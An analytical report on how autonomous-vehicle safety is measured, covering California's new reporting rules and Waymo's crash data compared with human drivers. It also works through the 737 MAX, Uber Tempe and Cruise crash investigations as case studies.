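An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company reports how many minutes the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, whether it interfered with an active emergency, and whether it was on railway tracks. It also reports whether several of its cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other.

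These details bring the measure close to harm, including harm to third parties such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. But immobilisation is defined narrowly, and a stop does not count if the car later finishes its trip without anyone driving it, however long it blocked the street. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. One call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The California State Assembly also notes that the cars eventually finished their trips, so any stops that ended without someone driving the car would not count.

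A company could lower its disengagement count by having remote staff send advice to a stranded car, which doesn't count as driving it, and waiting for the car to move. The street would stay blocked in the meantime. Counting every stop in a traffic lane that lasts longer than a fixed time, however it ended, would include these cases.

#### Hard braking

Companies must report an event when a test car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). This applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The California DMV chose these thresholds to avoid collecting reports of benign manoeuvres and because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. Rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018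 and 2022.

The choice is less helpful for pedestrians. The usual speed limit in California's residential and business districts is 25 miles per hour, so a car that brakes hard for a child there produces no report.

Hard braking is also ambiguous, because it may have been a mistake or may have saved someone. The rest of the report helps to distinguish the two by giving the type of object the system detected, its distance and the closing speed. If an object was 20 metres away and the gap was closing at 10 metres per second, a collision was two seconds away. If the system recognised no object, the braking was probably an error. These details make the measure a better indication of harm than the count alone.

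The easiest way to game the measure would be to program the car to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared whenever possible. This would sometimes make the ride smoother, but it would sometimes make the car hit a pedestrian harder.

#### Collisions and mileage

Collision reports come closest to measuring harm. Companies must send the DMV the full report that federal rules require for each crash in California, and must keep doing so even if the federal government drops its own requirement. A crash is harder to hide than a takeover because it often involves other people. Companies can still mislead regulators about a crash. In 2023 the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian. Collision reports also cannot help the first victim, because companies file them after the crash. Whether automated cars crash less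 than human drivers is a separate question, and the answer depends as much on how the two are compared as on the number of crashes.

Every rate depends on mileage, which measures exposure rather than harm. The reports give each vehicle's total miles in automated mode without dividing them by type of road. Hard braking counts as an event only on faster roads, but the mileage covers all roads, so a company can improve its rate by driving more on slow streets, without changing the car. If a company has ten hard-braking events in 100,000 miles and then adds 80,000 miles on slow streets, its rate improves from one event every 10,000 miles to one every 18,000.

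### Which duties now apply

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately, but testing reports on system failures, immobilisations, braking and mileage became compulsory 120 days after the rules' effective date. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, these reports have been due since 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on deployed vehicles were due on 30 September. The collision rules have no such delay. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) states that the new rules do not change the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which robotaxi companies must also meet.

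The DMV can now also restrict where and when a fleet drives. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", which it defines by the likelihood of severe injury rather than by any score. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from freeways on that ground (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that several of the cars had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

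A deployed car can do all of that without producing an entry in the new reports, as long as it doesn't crash or get stuck. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees it happen has been able to write a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no specified penalty, and after a traffic stop the company itself has to forward it to the DMV.

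## Crash rates compared with human drivers

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo could cite its injury record when California banned its cars from freeways, but the record does not contradict the ban, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to make a similar comparison there.

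The comparison with human drivers on surface streets is the strongest evidence that a developer can measure performance by harm. It is based on a count of crashes that hurt people, and a company can't change that count by telling its test drivers to wait before taking over.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo bases its figures on 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

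| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts in the top three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, so they may be off by one or two. A crash counts no matter who caused it, and its severity is that of the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

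With only three serious crashes, chance could have made the number unusually low. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, but even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the figure for human drivers.

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48 per cent, so rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

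### How researchers build the human baseline

The 1,024 injury crashes that human drivers would have had are an estimate. Waymo's researchers calculated it from police reports and official figures for miles driven, and each step of the calculation can change the result.

To match the roads Waymo uses, the human baseline includes passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, except those on freeways. It weights each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80 per cent of its miles downtown, the right baseline is 4.2, even if the county average is only 2.

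Comparisons of crash rates have to use the same unit for both sides. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash per 100 miles. Waymo's rate is the second kind, since it divides the number of Waymos involved in crashes by the miles Waymos drove. An American crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile, instead of crashed vehicles per mile, would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

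Unreported crashes distort the comparison in the same direction. Companies must report every injury crash to the federal government, but human drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. The 32 per cent is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities.

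The choice of outcomes matters because companies have had to report contacts too slight for most people to mention to the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. We would learn little about harm from counting every contact. Waymo refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes in June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). These outcomes are closer to harm than the minor collisions they replaced, and Waymo still offers the figures for minor collisions as a download, although a company that chooses its own outcomes could choose flattering ones.

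Some differences remain. The mileage data don't include the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. None of the cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, including the drunk drivers.

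### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, tested the result with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, left the human figures as the police recorded them and removed minor incidents from the companies' figures instead. They took 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and discarded duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 159 of the remaining 736 incidents to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving with no one at the wheel.

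Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on very few crashes. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

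The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction in crash rate runs from 60 to 75 per cent. Its width depends almost entirely on the 64 Waymo crashes, far more than on the human mileage. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects to the size of the Waymo sample, which is tiny beside the 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places. The objection is stronger for rare outcomes, such as crashes with cyclists, of which Waymo had three.

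The two baselines differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure to about 1.9. The same correction makes the two baselines almost equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still more than three times as high. Geography probably explains much of the gap, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including its suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's baseline is better matched to its driving, but with a baseline of 1.9, its reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be 64 per cent instead of 90.

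IIHS also points out that 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody on board, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. Empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, although the people who would have been hurt are still safe. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats account for only a small part of the difference.

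Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. According to Waymo, a study of 25 million miles found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out an earlier study of the same kind with Waymo's participation, so this evidence is less independent than the IIHS study.

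Even IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, and no other company publishes enough data for a comparison. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* points out that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. The IIHS sample includes 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, but nobody outside Cruise can tell whether that is many or few for the distance driven. The good results therefore apply only to Waymo, which chose to publish its mileage, and don't show that driverless cars in general are safer.

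### What mileage can prove

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to learn anything about them. If a car causes deaths at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none is:

probability of no deaths = e^(−rate × miles)

The chance that a fleet has no deaths falls to 5 per cent when its death rate multiplied by the miles it has driven equals about 3. If a fleet has had no deaths, the 95 per cent upper bound on its death rate is therefore about 3 divided by its miles. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet has to drive about 250 million miles without a death before its upper bound falls to the human rate.

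In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but that distance is too short to show that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo has since passed 250 million miles, but people have also died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after he rode into the back of a Waymo and another car hit him. Waymo's cars didn't start either crash, but a comparison that ignores fault for human drivers has to ignore it for Waymo too. Each fatal crash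 raises the bound:

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound | Miles needed to get down to 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ miles | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ miles | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ miles | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ miles | 646 million |

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would be a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, with an upper bound of 2.3. The best estimate would be well below 1.2, but the data could not rule out a rate nearly twice that figure.

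The target of 1.2 is also rough because it counts deaths on all roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo's rates count vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets. The IIHS figure of 2.2 counts vehicles, as Waymo's rates do. With 2.2 as the target, a fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles to show a lower rate, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate figure for them.

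Software updates make the problem harder. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so the record may come from a different system than the one now on the road. If the mileage count restarted with every release, no release would complete it. Waymo drove roughly 12 million miles a month on average between the end of 2024 and June 2026, and at that pace 250 million miles would take about 20 months.

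Waymo pools data from all its versions, as researchers have done in studies of automatic emergency braking, and notes that recent miles dominate the total, with about four-fifths dating from after 2024. Injury crashes also reveal a problem much sooner than deaths do. In 12 million miles, Waymo would expect about eight injury crashes at its usual rate, while average human drivers would have about 45, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would be obvious within weeks. An update that made the cars worse only at recognising people in wheelchairs could hurt several people before anyone noticed a change in the total. To find that kind of fault, the company has to test for it before release.

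### What a total can hide

Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical case in which automated driving halves the number of road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In numbers, it might look like this:

| Deaths per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Net risk has fallen by half, but pedestrians' share of deaths has risen from a fifth to four-fifths. They get little in return, since most of the people saved were riding in vehicles.

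Someone who cares only about the total will accept this, because 50 more people survive each year and a pedestrian's life is worth no more than a passenger's. Waymo argues similarly against waiting for perfect technology, citing modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than holding them back for years. Koopman and Widen would instead treat safety as a set of limits that a system must meet together, which could include one on net risk and another on the risk to pedestrians.

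The case for separate limits is strongest when the developer can fix the problem. If engineers can fix whatever is killing the extra 20 pedestrians, the choice is between 50 deaths and 30, and a company that reports only the total has less reason to look for the fix. If they can't fix it, the two views conflict, and a limit on pedestrian deaths would increase total deaths.

Waymo's injury data show no shift of this kind. Pedestrian crashes make up 4 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 9 per cent of those expected with human drivers. Cyclists' share is also slightly lower, at 5 per cent compared with about 6 per cent, and motorcyclists' share is roughly 4 per cent in both cases. Every group has fewer injury crashes than expected with human drivers.

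The evidence is stronger for pedestrians than for cyclists. At the lower human rates in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes are clearly fewer than 23, but its nine cyclist crashes could differ from 14 by chance. This comparison is unfavourable to Waymo because the IIHS rates include quiet suburbs and leave out unreported crashes. The study's own estimate for cyclists, based on three Waymo crashes, ranged from 62 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers had to nearly four times as many. Because fatal crashes are so few, none of these figures can show whether the mix of people killed has changed.

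Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis could also add to the harm by attracting passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Waymo replies that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total traffic by more than 80 per cent, but that is the wrong test because the effect depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. Waymo's published rates are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, injury crashes would fall if more than about 18 per cent of Waymo's miles, including empty ones, replaced human driving, even if every other trip it replaced had been perfectly safe. Waymo's share is probably well above that, but the calculation leaves out what happens to people who still depend on a bus service after it has lost its passengers.

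### Harm without a crash

A crash rate leaves out people whom a robotaxi harms without a collision. It includes a crash in which another car runs into a Waymo that has stopped in the road, but not the death of someone in a burning building while a fire engine waits behind that Waymo.

San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and the fire department's list later reached the 74 mentioned earlier. In some incidents, cars drove into closed streets or emergency scenes, and one dragged downed power lines and yellow barrier tape along the road. In a separate incident, a robotaxi entered an intersection on a green light and hit a fire engine that was using its siren, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. That collision belongs in the crash statistics, but if the fire engine had braked in time and lost a minute, the same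 mistake by the robotaxi would not have appeared in them.

Eleven of the 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen treat this as a possible pattern of harm to vulnerable people, but note that the district has some of the busiest emergency services in the country. More emergency calls give robotaxis more chances to get in the way, so the number alone doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there.

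It's also hard to say how much harm the 74 incidents did. Researchers could estimate it by comparing response times on calls where a robotaxi blocked the way with those on similar calls where none did, and then following what happened to the patients. Waymo's 82 per cent figure covers only injuries in crashes, so the total effect on people's safety could be somewhat smaller.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

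On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 in the morning, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened its inquiry with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which reports that parents were dropping off their children, a crossing guard was on duty, and several vehicles were double-parked. The girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries.

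Waymo's account focuses on what the car did after the child appeared. KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Ramesh, a journalist at the American Bazaar, reports that Waymo also ran a peer-reviewed model of the same situation, in which a fully attentive human driver would probably have hit her at a higher speed. Waymo put that speed at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a much worse injury.

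NHTSA asked instead whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Its inquiry covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what this one did after the impact. The comparison with a modelled driver can't show whether the car was cautious enough, because it concerns the response to a child who has already appeared. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing double-parked cars outside a school.

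A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, released a preliminary account on 3 March: NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Santa Monica Lookout quotes its finding that the speed limit at the spot was 25 miles per hour, but that the car had left a 15-mile-per-hour zone only about 40 feet earlier. The distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its speeds. Going from 17 to 6 takes about the same distance as going from 15.9 to a standstill:

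17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9²

If the car had still been travelling at 15 mph and had begun to brake equally hard at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. This is a rough calculation rather than a reconstruction of the crash, because the speeds are approximate and she would have had slightly longer to run into or out of the car's path. But it shows that whether the collision was avoidable could depend on the answer to NHTSA's question, even if no human driver could have reacted faster.

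The car was well within the speed limit when it hit her. An academic interviewed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* said that Waymos, unlike many human drivers, obey the speed limit in school zones, and that the collision would have been far worse at a higher speed. That is a fair defence if the standard is the average driver, but the European and UN rules described earlier compare automated cars with a competent and careful driver. By that standard, driving at 17 miles per hour past double-parked cars at drop-off time is harder to defend.

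Neither federal inquiry appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB still marked its account as preliminary in September 2026. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and has not announced a result. The agency can close or expand the evaluation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a separate recall query, which NHTSA opened in November over Waymo's behaviour around school buses.

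## Crash investigations in which the system did what it was designed to do

Investigators have published much fuller accounts of three earlier cases than of the Santa Monica collision. These are the two crashes that led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, the death of a pedestrian hit by a test car in Tempe, Arizona, and the injury of a woman dragged along a street by a robotaxi in San Francisco. In each case, the software behaved largely as its designers had intended, and people died or were severely injured. The accounts are detailed enough to show where the process failed between identifying a harm and testing for it.

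### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model. During development, Boeing found that the engines pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing responded in part by adding a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

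NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. It was active only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reported angle was still too high.

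The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. These sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 that such sensors had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The version of MCAS on an American military tanker used two sensors.

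Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. By the usual aviation figures, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people, must be rarer than once in a billion hours and must not result from a single fault.

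The "major" rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily notice an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed these assumptions. According to the House Transportation Committee, the guidance is based on the presumption that pilots complete the procedure within four seconds.

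Boeing checked the rating in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It didn't simulate a cause of the movement, such as a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only the movement itself to deal with.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java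 Sea with 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines flight left Addis Ababa, its left sensor began reading 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, then pushed it down again after the captain had partly corrected it. The data suggest that this crew did switch off the electric trim. But the stabiliser was still pointing the aircraft down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Two brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

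The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on the pilots. The crews in both accidents, and the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions.

The House committee's staff found that people at Boeing had raised the problem before certification. In December 2015, an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's trim, attendees at a meeting discussed what a falsely high reading would do. The minutes record that other systems would react to the failure, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that MCAS did not need to be redesigned. Their entry on the trim problem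 reads "No real requirement violation". Another engineer had written that he didn't think this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim, which is close to what happened on the Lion Air flight.

Boeing also had evidence that four seconds could be optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it told the FAA. The session simulated a steep, tightening turn, so it didn't directly contradict the rating for normal flight. But it showed that a delay of a few seconds in a pilot's response could make a manageable failure fatal. The committee also cites an international review that found no studies supporting the FAA's figures for pilots' reactions.

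In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. The company told the NTSB that pilots had then reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its rating unchanged. The House staff criticise Boeing for not repeating its analysis of what would happen if parts failed.

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid new training requirements for pilots. It had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. On 200 firm orders, the discount would have come to at least $200 million. The FAA also let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, so most pilots did not know the function existed.

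The committee's staff describe the MAX as "a compliant airplane" and treat its two crashes as proof that the certification system is flawed. They worked for the Democratic majority, and WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the committee's Republicans did not endorse their report. The staff's own evidence shows that the aircraft was less compliant than the phrase suggests. Boeing's internal requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with recovery from a dive, but it did so in both accidents. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. The FAA hadn't required that alert for safety, but once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one.

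Better verification might therefore have caught part of the problem, since checking MCAS against the dive requirement with a faulty sensor could have exposed the conflict. The more serious error came earlier, when Boeing rated the hazard. It had listed the right hazard but set the severity by assuming pilots would respond in a way it had tested only without the accompanying alerts. Engineers who then built MCAS to the standard for a "major" hazard could meet every reliability target and still leave the aircraft at risk of crashing if one sensor failed.

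### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was crossing mid-block, and no parked vehicle hid her.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software was meant to handle a person in the road. The software classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as driving along a lane. If the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It assumed that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that a pedestrian would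 cross there if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian and measured her speed.

The software also treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking of more than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then delayed braking for one second, or until the test driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver at this point. If braking within those limits could prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to lessen an impact it could not avoid.

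Uber told investigators that it wanted to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The company relied on the test driver to handle emergencies, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off during automated driving.

This is how the software interpreted Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
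| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the one-second suppression began. At 0.2 seconds, the car sounded its alert and began to slow gently. The test driver had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

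A rough calculation suggests that the lost tracking history mattered more than the suppressed second, which attracted a lot of attention. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Under Uber's limits, braking needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full strength, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. If it had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, it would have had about 48 metres in which to stop, and would have needed only about 42 under the same limits.

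Uber chose the limits. Police estimated that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres if the brakes reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This finding complicates the use of Tempe as an example of a bad specification. But the board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and too little protection against the inattention that automation encourages. It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and it had cut the crew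 of each car from two people to one. The board listed Herzberg's crossing, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight as further factors.

The automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The flaw was an assumption about where people cross. A brick path across the central reservation and four city signs telling people not to cross were already evidence against that assumption. After the crash, the city counted 66 people on foot along the stretch in one day, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Injury records would not have revealed the risk, because no pedestrian had been hurt there in ten years.

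### Uber's ride measures

Uber tracked its progress with measures similar to California's disengagement counts. In March 2017, the news site Recode published internal figures for one week in which 43 cars drove 20,354 miles. Drivers took over for any reason about once every 0.8 miles, which Uber called miles per intervention. "Critical" interventions, which probably prevented injury or serious damage, came about once every 200 miles. Uber also tracked miles per "bad experience", meaning jerks and hard braking that were more likely to make passengers uncomfortable than to hurt anyone.

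Miles per critical intervention is a reasonable proxy for harm, though it has all the problems of judging a takeover. Miles per bad experience can conflict with safety, as California's hard-braking reports can. Suppose a car brakes hard 100 times in 1,000 miles, 99 times for no reason and once for a pedestrian. It scores 10 miles per bad experience. If engineers stop it from braking hard at all, its score will be perfect, but it will hit the pedestrian.

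Press reports allege that Uber was under pressure of this kind. The New York Times reported days after the crash that the cars had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention. In November 2018, Business Insider, drawing on employees and internal emails, reported that managers preparing a demonstration for the new chief executive wanted no more than one bad experience per ride. Engineers had reportedly restricted the car's ability to brake hard or swerve.

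The NTSB confirmed that Uber restricted emergency braking, and it found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. But it did not attribute the restriction to passenger comfort or to a demonstration in any of its findings, so the alleged motive remains unproven. Uber's stated reason was also a real safety concern, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

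### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither covered safety engineering practice. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their evidence into a single timeline and drew his own engineering lessons.

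Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes what the car was supposed to do after a collision. One part of the software detected the impact and chose a response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others.

Pulling over was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", which the industry defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, and that the document defining the term explicitly excludes safety from its scope. Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, since a car that stays in its lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But the definition is about the risk of a crash and doesn't mention a person who may be trapped under the car.

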